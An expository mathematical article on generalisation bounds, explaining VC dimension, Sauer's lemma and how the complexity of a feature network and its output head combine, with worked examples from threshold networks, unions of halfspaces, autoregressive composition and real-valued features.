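# How the complexity of a feature network and its output head combine in generalisation bounds

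## The two-part classifier and what a generalisation guarantee says

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "dog" or "no dog" to a photograph. A learning algorithm uses labelled examples to choose a classifier, and a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse that classifier can do on new inputs than on those examples. Such theorems are the subject of statistical learning theory, much of which goes back to the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. In the 1960s they began to derive bounds from the richness of the collection of classifiers that the algorithm chooses from.

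Many classifiers consist of two functions. A feature map φ turns the input x into a list of numbers, the features, and a head g turns the features into a label, so the classifier is g(φ(x)). The feature map comes from a class Φ and the head from a class G. The composed class G∘Φ contains every classifier g(φ(x)) with φ in Φ and g in G. A guarantee for the whole classifier depends on the richness of G∘Φ. The question is then how that richness depends on Φ and G, and how the guarantee changes when one part is fixed.

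Image networks are the usual example. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of up to 152 layers to classify the photographs of the ImageNet collection. Suppose we cut a network of this kind just before its last layer, and 2,048 numbers come out for each photograph. Then φ is everything before the cut, and g is the last layer, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "dog" if the total is zero or more. *Network In Network* (2013) already described convolutional networks this way, with the convolutional layers as feature extractors and a conventional classifier on top. Other cuts and other heads are possible. In *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), the features are again the last hidden layer, but the head is a nearest-neighbour rule, which has no parameters.

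### Training error, population error and the gap

Let P be the distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label, and let the sample be n independent draws from P. The training error of a classifier is the fraction of the n examples that it labels wrongly. Its population error is the probability that it labels a fresh draw from P wrongly. The generalisation gap is the population error minus the training error. We don't know P, so we can't compute the population error directly, which is why a bound on the gap is useful.

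The gap is easy to bound for a classifier chosen before seeing the sample. Its training error is an average of n independent zeros and ones, each with expected value equal to the population error. Hoeffding's inequality implies that the two errors differ by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With n = 10,000, they are within 0.014 of each other with at least 95% probability.

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a learned classifier, because the algorithm chooses the classifier using the same examples used to measure its training error. For example, a classifier could memorise the training photographs with their labels and answer "no dog" to everything else. Its training error would be zero, but its population error would be roughly the fraction of new photographs that show a dog.

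The standard solution is to bound the gap between training error and population error for every classifier the algorithm could have returned. These classifiers form the hypothesis class H, which must be fixed before the data are drawn. A bound that holds for all of H at once is a uniform convergence bound, and it applies to whichever classifier the algorithm returns. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) show in *Understanding Machine Learning* that if every classifier in H has a training error within ε/2 of its population error, then the classifier with the lowest training error has a population error within ε of the best in H. This is because the selected classifier's training error can be up to ε/2 below its population error, and the best classifier's can be up to ε/2 above.

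When H is finite, we can add up the failure probabilities of its members, which gives 2|H| exp(−2nε²). For a million classifiers and n = 10,000, the 95% tolerance rises only from 0.014 to 0.030. But a layer with real-valued weights gives infinitely many classifiers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest, as a rough estimate, counting the values that a 64-bit number can take. This makes the class finite again, but the answer then depends on how the machine stores numbers.

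### Counting labelings

We cannot use a sample to distinguish two classifiers that agree on every point in it, so it is better to count the different patterns of labels, called labelings, that H can put on a finite set of points. The growth function Π_H(m) is the largest number of different labelings that H can produce on m points, over all choices of the points. With two labels, it is at most 2^m.

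The lecture notes *The Combinatorial Core of Learning* (2026), from the course Topics in Learning Theory, count the labelings that some simple classes can produce on m points. A threshold on the real line outputs 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they produce only m+1 labelings, one for each place the cut-off can fall relative to the points. Intervals, which output 1 between two end points and 0 elsewhere, produce 1 + m(m+1)/2. On ten points, thresholds produce 11 labelings and intervals produce 56, while the class of all functions produces 1,024.

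H shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labelings of that set. The VC dimension of H, written D, is the size of the largest set that H shatters; if H shatters arbitrarily large sets, D is infinite. Thresholds have D = 1, since no threshold gives 0 to the smaller of two numbers and 1 to the larger. Intervals have D = 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. The definition requires only one shattered set of size D, and H may fail to shatter other sets of the same size.

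D equals the number of parameters for many simple classes, but not in general. The functions sin(ωt) have only one parameter, ω, but their VC dimension is infinite when their sign gives the label. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses that D also doesn't measure how simple any one classifier is. If we flip the answer of every classifier in H on the same set of inputs, however complicated that set is, each classifier may look far more complicated. But H still produces exactly as many labelings as before, so D stays the same.

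What happens beyond D points is the subject of Sauer's lemma. By definition H cannot produce all 2^m labelings once m exceeds D, but that alone would allow it to produce all of them except one. Sauer's lemma rules this out. For m ≥ D ≥ 1,

Π_H(m) ≤ (em/D)^D.

The growth function doubles with each additional point up to D points, and beyond that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree D. For D = 10 and m = 100, there are about 10^30 possible labelings, and H produces at most about 2 × 10^14 of them.

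The proof counts the labelings that H produces on m points by first ignoring the last point. Each shortened labeling extends to the last point in either one way or both ways, so the total on m points equals the number of shortened labelings plus the number that extend both ways. The labelings that extend both ways cannot shatter D points, because adding the last point would then give a shattered set of size D+1. So if S(m, D) is the largest count possible for m points and dimension D, then S(m, D) ≤ S(m−1, D) + S(m−1, D−1). This is the rule behind Pascal's triangle, and it bounds S(m, D) by the sum of the binomial coefficients "m choose i" for i from 0 to D, which is at most (em/D)^D.

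### Halfspaces

The head in the dog example belongs to the class of halfspaces. A halfspace in R^d outputs +1 where w·x + b ≥ 0 and −1 elsewhere, for some weight vector w and constant b. This class has VC dimension d+1.

To see that the VC dimension is at least d+1, take the origin and the d unit vectors e₁, …, e_d. Give the origin any label y₀ and each eᵢ any label yᵢ, where every label is +1 or −1. Set b = y₀/2 and let the i-th weight be yᵢ. The total at the origin is y₀/2, which has the right sign. The total at eᵢ is yᵢ + y₀/2, which has the same sign as yᵢ because y₀/2 is smaller in size than yᵢ. The classifier can therefore produce every labeling of these d+1 points.

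For the other direction, any d+2 points x₁, …, x_{d+2} have coefficients αᵢ, not all zero, with Σαᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σαᵢ = 0, because these are d+1 linear equations in d+2 unknowns. Since the coefficients sum to zero but are not all zero, at least one is negative. If a halfspace labeled the points with negative coefficients −1 and the rest +1, each product αᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) would be zero or more, and strictly positive wherever αᵢ is negative, so the sum of the products would be positive. But the sum is w·Σαᵢxᵢ + bΣαᵢ = 0. Therefore no halfspace gives this labeling, and no set of d+2 points is shattered.

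The strict inequality needs care because points can lie exactly on the boundary. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, points out that a standard textbook proof for halfspaces through the origin overlooks such points. When the constant b is included, the condition Σαᵢ = 0 handles them.

With 2,048 features, then, the class of heads has D = 2,049.

### The VC bound

The numerical examples all use one bound, which Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar (2018), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, give in their chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*. Let H have VC dimension D and let n ≥ D. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every classifier in H satisfies

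gap ≤ √(2D ln(en/D) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The first term accounts for the choice among the members of H. It comes from estimating the largest gap in the class, averaged over samples. To do this, we replace the unknown population with a second, imaginary sample of the same size and randomly swap examples between the two. The largest gap then depends on how well the labelings in H can match n random signs, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. For N labelings, this is at most √(2 ln N / n), and by Sauer's lemma N is at most (en/D)^D.

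If H could produce all 2^n labelings, the first term would be √(2 ln 2), about 1.18, for every n. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound would be useless however much data one collected. If N instead grows polynomially, ln N grows only like D ln n, and dividing by n drives the term to zero.

The second term accounts for the chance that the training sample is unrepresentative. Changing one example alters any training error by at most 1/n, so the largest gap is rarely far from its average. With n = 10,000, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the term only from 0.012 to 0.026, so demanding much higher confidence loosens the bound only slightly.

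With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap comes out as follows for halfspaces on 10 features and on 2,048 features.

| n | 10 features (D = 11) | 2,048 features (D = 2,049) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.143 | 1.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.451 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

The entry 1.04 is vacuous. The constants in such bounds vary with the proof. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* also gives an older form of this bound, √((8D ln(2en/D) + 8 ln(4/δ)) / n). For D = 11 and n = 10,000, the older form gives 0.28, about twice the value from the newer one.

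Some dependence on D is unavoidable if the bound must hold for every distribution. Mohri and colleagues also prove that for any learning algorithm there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, its error exceeds the best in H by more than √(D/(320n)). According to MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension*, a set of course notes, a class of two-label classifiers has uniform convergence across all distributions exactly when D is finite. So √(D/n) is the right order for the worst distribution, up to a constant and a logarithm. The distribution at hand may be much easier, but the formula doesn't account for that. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that a uniform convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

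However large n is, the bound applies to the classifier's error in use only if the n examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' data. Ten thousand consecutive frames of one video are not independent. If the sample contains daylight photographs but users take theirs at night, the bound limits only the population error for daylight photographs.

### Four cases

The D in the formula is a property of the whole class H, which must contain every classifier that could have been chosen using the sample. For a two-part classifier, H therefore depends on which parts were chosen using the sample. Four cases are common, and a bound for one can be badly wrong for another.

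Most networks learn both parts from the same data, so H is the full composed class G∘Φ, and the label counts of the two parts multiply.

Sometimes the head is fixed in advance and only the features depend on the sample, so H consists of g∘φ for one given g and all φ in Φ. *Network In Network*, for example, dropped the trainable layers at the top of the network, averaged each final feature map over the image and passed the averages to the function that turns scores into class probabilities. This last stage has no parameters, so training fits only the layers below it.

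The reverse arrangement is to train a head on frozen features. φ has already been trained on other data, so H contains g∘φ for this one φ and every g in G. If H shatters a set of photographs, then G shatters their feature vectors, so the VC dimension of H is at most that of G. In the dog example it is at most 2,049, even if φ has a billion weights.

This number is valid only if φ is fixed independently of the sample that trains the head, as Mohammadigohari and Mücke (2026) stress in *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations*. Fine-tuning φ on that sample or using it to pick a training checkpoint breaks this condition. Even using the sample to choose among a few finished feature maps loosens the guarantee slightly. Mohammadigohari and Mücke also construct a family of feature maps, each of which singles out one half of the sample points. For any one map in the family, the heads' ability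 to fit random signs shrinks like 1/√n, but it does not shrink with n when the map is chosen using the sample.

*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) gives a practical example of a small eight-label head for language models. On fixed features, its VC dimension is more than 400 times smaller than that of a linear head on 3,584 features. The paper also notes that this comparison becomes vacuous when both heads sit on a network with millions of weights still being trained, because those weights dominate the joint VC dimension.

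Finally, several tasks, each with its own sample and its own head g₁, …, g_T, can share one feature map φ. Each head is learned from its own task's data only, while φ is learned from the data of all the tasks, so dividing the total VC dimension by the total sample size would not show how well any particular task is covered.

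## Why label counts multiply and dimensions roughly add

When training chooses both the feature map and the head, the VC bound depends on the VC dimension of the whole composed class G∘Φ. We seldom know this dimension directly, but we often know the dimensions of the parts. If the features take only finitely many values, we can use those dimensions to bound that of the composed class by counting labelings. The usual case is a list of k features, φ(x) = (b₁(x), …, b_k(x)), where each bᵢ outputs 0 or 1 and comes from its own class Bᵢ.

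### The product rule

A feature map turns m inputs into a table with m rows, one row of features for each input. Let Π_Φ(m) be the largest number of different tables that the feature maps in a class Φ can produce on m fixed inputs. With k yes/no features, a table has mk entries, so Π_Φ(m) is at most 2^(mk). With real-valued features, Π_Φ(m) can be infinite, and then the argument below gives no useful bound.

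Now pick one table. Two feature maps that produce it may differ on other inputs, but they hand the head the same m rows, so for our purposes they are interchangeable. The heads in G can label m rows in at most Π_G(m) ways. If some rows coincide, every head gives them the same label, which can only reduce the number. So each table leads to at most Π_G(m) labelings, there are at most Π_Φ(m) tables, and

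Π_{G∘Φ}(m) ≤ Π_Φ(m) · Π_G(m).

We can split Φ in the same way. Each table has k columns, and Bᵢ can produce at most Π_{Bᵢ}(m) versions of column i. The number of tables is therefore at most the product of these k bounds.

In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) proved the rule for any feedforward network whose units each output one of two values. They ordered the units so that each receives only the original inputs and the outputs of earlier units. The first unit can label the m inputs in at most Π₁(m) ways. For each of these labelings, the second unit receives m fixed inputs and can label them in at most Π₂(m) ways, and so on up to the output unit. The whole network therefore produces at most Π₁(m) · Π₂(m) · … labelings, with one factor per unit.

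For example, on ten points of the real line, one threshold produces 11 labelings, so a pair of thresholds produces 121 tables. If the head outputs 1 where exactly one of the two thresholds does, the composed classifiers are intervals, which produce 56 labelings. The product is too high because swapping the two cut-offs changes the table but not the interval, and because two equal cut-offs always give the all-zero labeling. The dimensions do add exactly, since each threshold has VC dimension 1 and intervals have VC dimension 2.

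Suppose G also contains the opposite head, which outputs 0 inside the interval and 1 outside. These two heads can give a single row either label, so G has VC dimension 1. The composed class now includes the complements of intervals, which can pick out the outer two of three points, something no interval can do. Its VC dimension is 3, again the sum.

### From counts to dimensions

Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Let dᵢ be the VC dimension of Bᵢ, let d_G be that of G, and let d be the total of all of them. If every dimension is at least 1 and m ≥ d, Sauer's lemma gives

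ln Π_{G∘Φ}(m) ≤ d₁ ln(em/d₁) + … + d_k ln(em/d_k) + d_G ln(em/d_G).

The sum has N = k+1 terms. For a given total d, it is largest when every class has dimension d/N, and this gives Baum and Haussler's form of the bound:

Π_{G∘Φ}(m) ≤ (Nem/d)^d.

To shatter m points, the composed class must produce 2^m labelings, which requires m ≤ d log₂(Nem/d). The left side grows in proportion to m and the right side only logarithmically, so the inequality must fail eventually. Try m = 2d log₂(eN). The right side becomes d log₂(eN · 2 log₂(eN)). For N ≥ 2, the number 2 log₂(eN) is smaller than eN, so the right side is smaller than d log₂((eN)²), which is m. The composed class cannot shatter that many points, and therefore

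VC(G∘Φ) < 2d log₂(eN).

The bound includes a logarithm because the number of labelings a class can produce keeps growing after the number of points m passes the class's dimension. If six classes each have dimension 10, one of them can produce 2^10 labelings on 10 points, which is 10 bits. If the dimensions simply added, the composed class would have dimension 60. But on 60 points, Sauer's lemma allows each class up to (6e)^10 labelings, or about 40 bits. Six classes with 40 bits each might therefore shatter many more than 60 points, and the bound has to allow for this whether or not the particular classes can do it.

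### One head, or a class of heads

In 1989, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth combined k yes/no features with a single fixed head, such as "output 1 if any feature is 1". They showed that the resulting class has VC dimension O((d₁+…+d_k) log k), where O hides a constant factor. The head adds no term of its own because a fixed function labels a given table in only one way.

This covers many geometric classifiers. For example, *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that output 1 inside a ball. Balls in d-dimensional Euclidean space have VC dimension d+1, so unions of k balls have VC dimension O(dk log k). Such unions come up in active learning, where an algorithm picks examples for people to label. Some of these algorithms try to cover a dataset with k balls and select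 the centres for labelling.

Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Simple Learners*, replaced the single head by a class G and proved that

VC(G∘Φ) ≤ c_k · (d₁ + … + d_k + VC(G)), with c_k = O(log k).

So learning the head adds about as much to the bound as learning one more feature from a class of the same dimension. This addition is small for a threshold head but not for every head. If G contains all functions of k yes/no features, VC(G) is 2^k and dominates the sum, although a different count gives a much tighter bound when the features are frozen.

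Their proof uses the product rule with a different estimate for each factor. Suppose the composed class shatters m points. A class of dimension dᵢ ≤ m/2 produces at most 2^(m·h(dᵢ/m)) labelings of them, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the binary entropy. (If some dimension is more than m/2, then m is less than twice that dimension and there is nothing left to prove.) The product of these counts must reach 2^m. After taking logarithms and dividing by m, we get

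1 ≤ h(d₁/m) + … + h(d_k/m) + h(d_G/m).

Each term is the share of the m bits that one class can supply, and the shares must add up to at least 1. The function h is concave, so the sum is at most k+1 times the value of h at the average of its arguments. With d again standing for the total dimension, that average is d/((k+1)m), and h must be at least 1/(k+1) there. Let x be the number below 1/2 with h(x) = 1/(k+1). Then d/((k+1)m) ≥ x, which rearranges to

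m ≤ d / ((k+1)x).

For large k, x is roughly 1/(k log₂ k), so the bound is roughly d log₂ k. Alon and colleagues state a slightly looser version, with kx in place of (k+1)x.

The result was needed for boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, each a little better than chance, into an accurate one. The head is usually a weighted vote, and a weighted vote over k classifiers is a halfspace in k dimensions, so the class G of heads has VC(G) ≤ k+1. If the weak classifiers come from a class of VC dimension D, the composed class has VC dimension O(Dk log k).

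The same count also limits what a vote can express. Suppose the weak classifiers are halfspaces in R^d, and we assume only that for any weighting of the examples, some halfspace has correlation at least γ with the correct labels. Alon and colleagues show that for fixed d there is a set of m points, with m of order (1/γ)^(2d/(d+1)), on which all 2^m labelings satisfy this condition. Votes over k halfspaces produce at most about m^((d+1)k) labelings of the set. For every possible labeling to be matched by some vote on at least three quarters of the points, the votes must produce a number of labelings exponential in m, so k must be at least of order m/(d log m). In high dimensions, a vote therefore needs close to 1/γ² weak classifiers, however the algorithm chooses the weights. With heads more complicated than votes, about 1/γ are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

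### A network with 61 weights

Suppose a network has 10 inputs, five threshold units as features and a threshold unit as the head. Each feature has 10 weights and a constant, and the head has 5 weights and a constant, so there are W = 5·11 + 6 = 61 adjustable numbers and N = 6 units. A threshold unit is a halfspace, whose VC dimension equals its number of weights including the constant, so the total dimension d is also 61.

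With these numbers, the count (Nem/d)^d allows about 2^414.2 labelings of 414 points, just enough to shatter them, but only about 2^414.4 labelings of 415 points, which is too few. So the VC dimension is at most 414. The closed form 2W log₂(eN) is easier to compute but gives 491. The entropy bound, averaged over all six classes, gives 412.

We can tighten the bound slightly because the features are yes/no answers. Five of them have only 32 possible combinations, so the head never labels more than 32 different rows, however many inputs there are. By Sauer's lemma, it can label them in at most (32e/6)^6, or about 9.3 million, ways. Replacing the head's growing factor with this constant lowers the bound from 414 to 384.

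Baum and Haussler show that a network with k hidden threshold units has VC dimension at least 2⌊k/2⌋ times its number of inputs, which is 40 here, with five hidden units and ten inputs. To see why, take 40 points in R^10, no eleven of them on a common hyperplane. In any labeling, the rarer label appears on at most 20 points. Split those into two groups of at most ten, and pass a hyperplane through each group so that it misses all the other points. Two threshold units, one for each side of a hyperplane, can detect a thin slab around it. Four hidden units are therefore enough to pick out exactly the points with the rarer label, and the head assigns them that label. The fifth unit is not needed.

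So the true value is between 40 and 384. Part of the gap comes from counting the same classifier many times. We can reorder the five features in 120 ways and flip the output of any of them without changing the classifier, as long as we adjust the head to match. Each classifier can therefore be counted up to 3,840 times, but this accounts for only about 12 of the roughly 400 bits.

The gap is wider still when we ask how many examples the network needs. Baum and Haussler prove that if the network fits at least 95% of (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε) training examples, with ε = 0.1, it will with near certainty reach 90% accuracy on new inputs. For this network, the formula gives about 148,000 examples. Their lower bound shows only that, on some distributions, any algorithm given 12 examples or fewer has at least a 1% chance of missing that accuracy. They also mention the engineer Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb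 of about ten examples per weight at this accuracy, which would be 610. They call the constant 32 an overestimate and say they made no serious attempt to reduce it.

The count can also include choices other than the values of the weights. Some training methods start with a large network and delete connections until only a few remain. The final network may have just 61 weights, but the sample also determined which 61 to keep. Baum and Haussler multiply the count by the number of ways to choose the remaining units and connections. This changes only the inside of the logarithm, which becomes 32NE′/ε, where E′ is the number of connections in the original network. If E′ is 10,000, the requirement rises from about 148,000 examples to about 327,000. Counting all 10,000 connections as if the network had kept them would instead raise it more than a hundredfold.

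### Is the logarithm necessary?

Baum and Haussler left open whether the logarithm was necessary or only a by-product of the proof. One threshold unit with w weights has dimension w, which suggested that a network with W weights has dimension of order W.

Unions are the simplest test of this. The head is fixed and outputs 1 if at least one of k features outputs 1, so any excess over the sum must come from the features. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa, 2018) and *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead, 2025) together give the following values, some of which others proved.

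| Class of features | VC dimension of the class | VC dimension of unions of k |
|---|---|---|
| Any class of dimension 1 | 1 | at most k, and equal to k for some classes |
| Open intervals on the line | 2 | 2k |
| Lines in the plane | 2 | 5 for k = 2, 9 for k = 3 |
| Halfplanes | 3 | 2k+1 |
| Halfspaces in R³ | 4 | at most 4k |
| Halfspaces in R^d, d ≥ 4 | d+1 | of order dk log k |

Adding the dimensions is exact for intervals. For halfplanes it overestimates, since ten of them have a total dimension of 30 but their unions have dimension 21. For lines it underestimates, giving 4 for two lines and 6 for three, so the sum is not an upper bound even for two very simple features.

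The last row is the theorem of Csikós and colleagues, which settled a question that Blumer and colleagues had raised almost thirty years earlier. The theorem holds from dimension 4 upward and cannot be extended to lower dimensions, because the bounds in the rows for halfplanes and for R³ have no logarithm.

For even d, the proof begins with rectangular boxes in d/2 dimensions. An earlier result gives a collection of on the order of dk log k boxes such that, for any subset of them, some k points hit every box in the subset and avoid all the others. That result needs at least two dimensions, so the proof requires d ≥ 4.

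The rest of the proof swaps the roles of boxes and points. A point q is in a box if each coordinate qᵢ lies between the box's limits xᵢ and xᵢ′, that is, if xᵢ ≤ qᵢ and 1/xᵢ′ ≤ 1/qᵢ. So we turn each box into a point in R^d with coordinates xᵢ and 1/xᵢ′, and each point q into a box in R^d with one corner at the origin and side lengths qᵢ and 1/qᵢ. The old point lies in the old box exactly when the new box contains the new point.

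The last step is to replace the new boxes with halfspaces. We stretch the coordinates so that, along each axis, consecutive values in the point set differ by a factor of more than d. A box with side lengths β₁, …, β_d then contains the same points of the set as the halfspace x₁/β₁ + … + x_d/β_d ≤ d. Inside the box, every term is at most 1, so the sum is at most d. For a point of the set outside the box, at least one term is more than d. Therefore, k halfspaces can pick out any subset of the points, and the number of points is of order dk log k.

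Some classes other than halfspaces also need the logarithm. Csikós and colleagues credit David Eisenstat with an abstract class of dimension 2 whose unions need it. Classes of dimension 1 never do, so 2 is the smallest dimension at which it can be needed.

A union of k halfspaces is also a threshold network with one hidden layer, because a threshold head can check whether at least one hidden unit is active. The network has k+1 units and roughly (d+2)k weights. So for inputs of dimension 4 or more, Baum and Haussler's bound of 2W log₂(eN) has the right order even for one hidden layer, and only the constant can improve.

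For networks with two or more hidden layers, the answer came much earlier. In *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, Maass (1994) constructed threshold networks with w weights whose VC dimension is of order w log w, even when every input is 0 or 1. Each weight stores a whole number, which carries many bits, and the network is built to extract these bits.

Maass's construction uses a table with r rows and r columns, where r is a power of 2 and every cell holds a word of log₂ r bits. An input names a row, a column and a position in the word, and the network should output the bit at that position. There are r² log₂ r such inputs, and to shatter them the network must be able to reproduce any such table. If no word appears twice in a column, the network can store, for each column and each possible word, the row where that word appears as a weight between 1 and r. For each word, one unit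 outputs 1 if the input's row number is at least the stored number, and another outputs 1 if it is at most that number. Both output 1 only for the word in the cell, and the next layer reads off the required bit. To handle columns with repeated words, Maass writes each word as the bitwise exclusive-or of two words from tables without such repeats, using one pair of tables for the upper half of the rows and another pair for the lower half.

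The network has at most 17r² connections, and only 8r² of them have weights that depend on the table. Its VC dimension is at least r² log₂ r, so it exceeds the number of table-dependent weights once r reaches 512, where there are about 2.1 million of them. The logarithm is unavoidable in theory, but in this construction the dimension exceeds the total number of connections only once r reaches 131,072, where there are about 275 billion.

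### How much the logarithm costs in a guarantee

We can bound the generalisation gap without computing the VC dimension by putting the product rule's count of labelings, M, into √(2 ln M / n), the term from which the VC bound is derived.

For the 61-weight network with n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the product rule gives ln M ≤ 61 ln(6e·10,000/61), or about 481, so the gap is at most 0.32. Putting D = 414 into the VC bound instead gives 0.60. This bound is looser because it includes the logarithm twice, once when we solve for the dimension and again when Sauer's lemma turns the dimension back into a count. If the dimensions simply added, D would be 61 and the bound would be 0.285. The logarithm raises this only to 0.32 when we use the product rule directly.

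This is because two different quantities describe the growth function. One is the VC dimension, the sample size m up to which the function doubles with each added point. The other is the power of m at which it grows when m is much larger. For unions of k halfspaces this power is O(dk), with no logarithm. Csikós and colleagues report that several papers confused the two quantities and assumed a VC dimension of O(dk). The mistake affected published results on coresets, which are small weighted samples that stand in for a large dataset in tasks such as clustering. The coreset sizes in those results need an extra factor of log k.

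### Applying one class repeatedly

So far composition has mostly made classes richer, but it can also make them poorer. In the simplest case, the head ignores its input, so the composed class contains one classifier and has VC dimension 0 whatever Φ is. More surprisingly, composing a class with itself can also make it poorer.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies functions f that read a string of bits and output one more bit, much as a language model produces the next word. We append the new bit to the string, apply f again, and after T steps take the last bit as the answer. For T = 2, the feature map appends f(x) to x, and the head applies f to the result.

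Their collapsing class uses D special strings of equal length, each with a 1 at both ends and a number from 1 to D in binary between them. The class has one function for every way to assign a bit to each special string. The function outputs the assigned bit on a special string, with or without extra zeros in front, and 0 on everything else. The class shatters the D special strings, so its VC dimension is D. If we append a function's output to its input and apply the function again, the second output is always 0. If the input was special, the appended bit makes it too long to be special. If the input was not special, the first output is 0, so the new string ends in 0 and is not special either. The VC dimension after two steps is therefore 0, even if the two steps use different functions from the class. The product rule would still allow a dimension well above D.

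There is also an upper limit on how much T steps can add. If each step uses its own function, the product rule applies step by step, and Joshi and colleagues obtain a dimension of at most 3TD log₂(2T/ln 2). If every step uses the same function, a cruder count gives a smaller bound. From m starting strings, T steps can reach only about m·2^T strings, and the function's labels on these strings determine every answer. The T-step class therefore produces at most Π_F(m·2^T) labelings, where F is the original class. By Sauer's lemma this is at most (em·2^T/D)^D, which gives a VC dimension of O(TD), without the factor log T.

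For some classes, the VC dimension after T steps does reach T·D. In Joshi and colleagues' example, each function stores T·D bits and outputs some of them in the first T−1 steps. On a string that contains such earlier outputs, a function can output 1 only if those outputs match its stored bits. Each of these strings therefore separates few functions, and the VC dimension of the one-step class stays at D. After T steps, the starting string determines which stored bit the function outputs, so the T-step class shatters T·D starting strings.

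A finite class cannot keep growing in this way, because each function yields exactly one T-step function. For example, threshold functions of the last d bits have real-valued weights, but there are only 2^O(d²) different functions of this kind, so the VC dimension after T steps is O(d²), however large T is.

In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) showed that a wide range of growth rates between these extremes is possible. For any whole-number rate r(T) that never decreases and satisfies r(S+T) ≤ r(S) + r(T), some class has a T-step VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T). They also proved that no single dimension of the original class can both identify the cases of slower-than-linear growth and bound the growth in each of them. If the original class has infinite VC dimension, the T-step dimension can be 0 for every even T while the task is impossible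 to learn for every odd T.

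## Real-valued features: where the count fails and what restores it

The product rule multiplies the number of feature tables by the number of ways the heads can label one table. With real-valued features, the number of tables is usually infinite. For example, if φ_w(x) = wx and w can be any real number, then every w gives a different feature value on the single input x = 1, so even one input produces infinitely many tables. The heads still label each table in at most Π_G(m) ways, but the product is infinite, so the rule gives no bound.

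The composed class may still be simple, because many tables can lead to the same labeling. So we could look for a measure of richness that stays finite for real-valued features, and hope that it combines with the VC dimension of the heads.

### Pseudo-dimension

The usual candidate for restoring the count is the pseudo-dimension. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the largest m for which there are inputs x₁, …, xₘ and levels y₁, …, yₘ such that, for every subset of the inputs, some function f in the class has f(xᵢ) > yᵢ on that subset and f(xᵢ) ≤ yᵢ on the rest. It is also the VC dimension of the regions under the graphs of the functions, and it equals the ordinary VC dimension when the functions output only 0 or 1.

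The functions wx have pseudo-dimension 1. For any nonzero input x₁ and level y₁, the condition wx₁ > y₁ confines w to a half-line. A second input gives a second half-line, and as w varies, the two conditions can produce at most three of the four combinations of true and false.

The VC dimension of the composed class is not, in general, even roughly the pseudo-dimension of Φ plus the VC dimension of G, as it would be if pseudo-dimensions behaved like VC dimensions. Two small examples show this.

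### A sine as the head

Suppose the features are still wx and G contains a single head, g(z) = sign(sin z). The features have dimension 1, and G has VC dimension 0 because it has only one member. But the composed class shatters the inputs 2, 4, 8, …, 2^m for every m.

To see this, let w = πc, where c is a number between 0 and 1 with binary expansion 0.c₁c₂…c_m1. Multiplying c by 2^i moves the binary point i places to the right, which gives a whole number whose last binary digit is cᵢ, plus a fraction strictly between 0 and 1 (the final 1 in c keeps the fraction from being zero). The sine of π times this number is positive if the whole number is even and negative if it is odd. So the label of the input 2^i is + if cᵢ = 0 and − if cᵢ = 1, and we can choose the digits freely.

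For example, c = 11/16, or 0.1011 in binary, gives the inputs 2, 4 and 8 the labels −, +, −. The features are 1.375π, 2.75π and 5.5π, and their sines are negative, positive and negative.

The sine causes this problem in composition because it goes up and down without end. A fixed head g that only increases does not raise the pseudo-dimension. For such a head, g(φ(x)) exceeds one level exactly when φ(x) passes some other level, so we can translate the levels back to the features.

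### Nested features under threshold heads

A threshold is an increasing function, so any one threshold head is safe. A class of threshold heads is not.

There are only countably many finite sets of natural numbers, so we can list them as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. For each j, define a feature map on the natural numbers by

φ_j(i) = j + ½ if i is in A_j, and φ_j(i) = j otherwise.

These functions are nested, meaning that each lies entirely below the next, since φ_j never exceeds j + ½ and φ_{j+1} is never less than j + 1. Their pseudo-dimension is therefore 1. Shattering two inputs, each with its own level, would require one function that is above the level only at the first input and another that is above it only at the second. This is impossible because one of the two functions is higher everywhere, so it is above the level at every input where the other is.

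The heads are thresholds on the real line, which have VC dimension 1. Applying the threshold j + ¼ to φ_j gives 1 on A_j and 0 elsewhere. For instance, if A₇ is {2, 5}, then φ₇ is 7.5 at 2 and 5, and 7 everywhere else, so the threshold 7.25 gives 1 at exactly 2 and 5. Every finite set of natural numbers is some A_j, so the composed class shatters every such set.

The VC dimension is infinite when training can choose both the feature map and the threshold, but at most 1 when either is fixed. If we fix the feature map φ_j, the thresholds give only three classifiers: A_j, everything and nothing. If we fix the threshold, there are again at most three, because at most one feature map has values on both sides of it and the others give everything or nothing.

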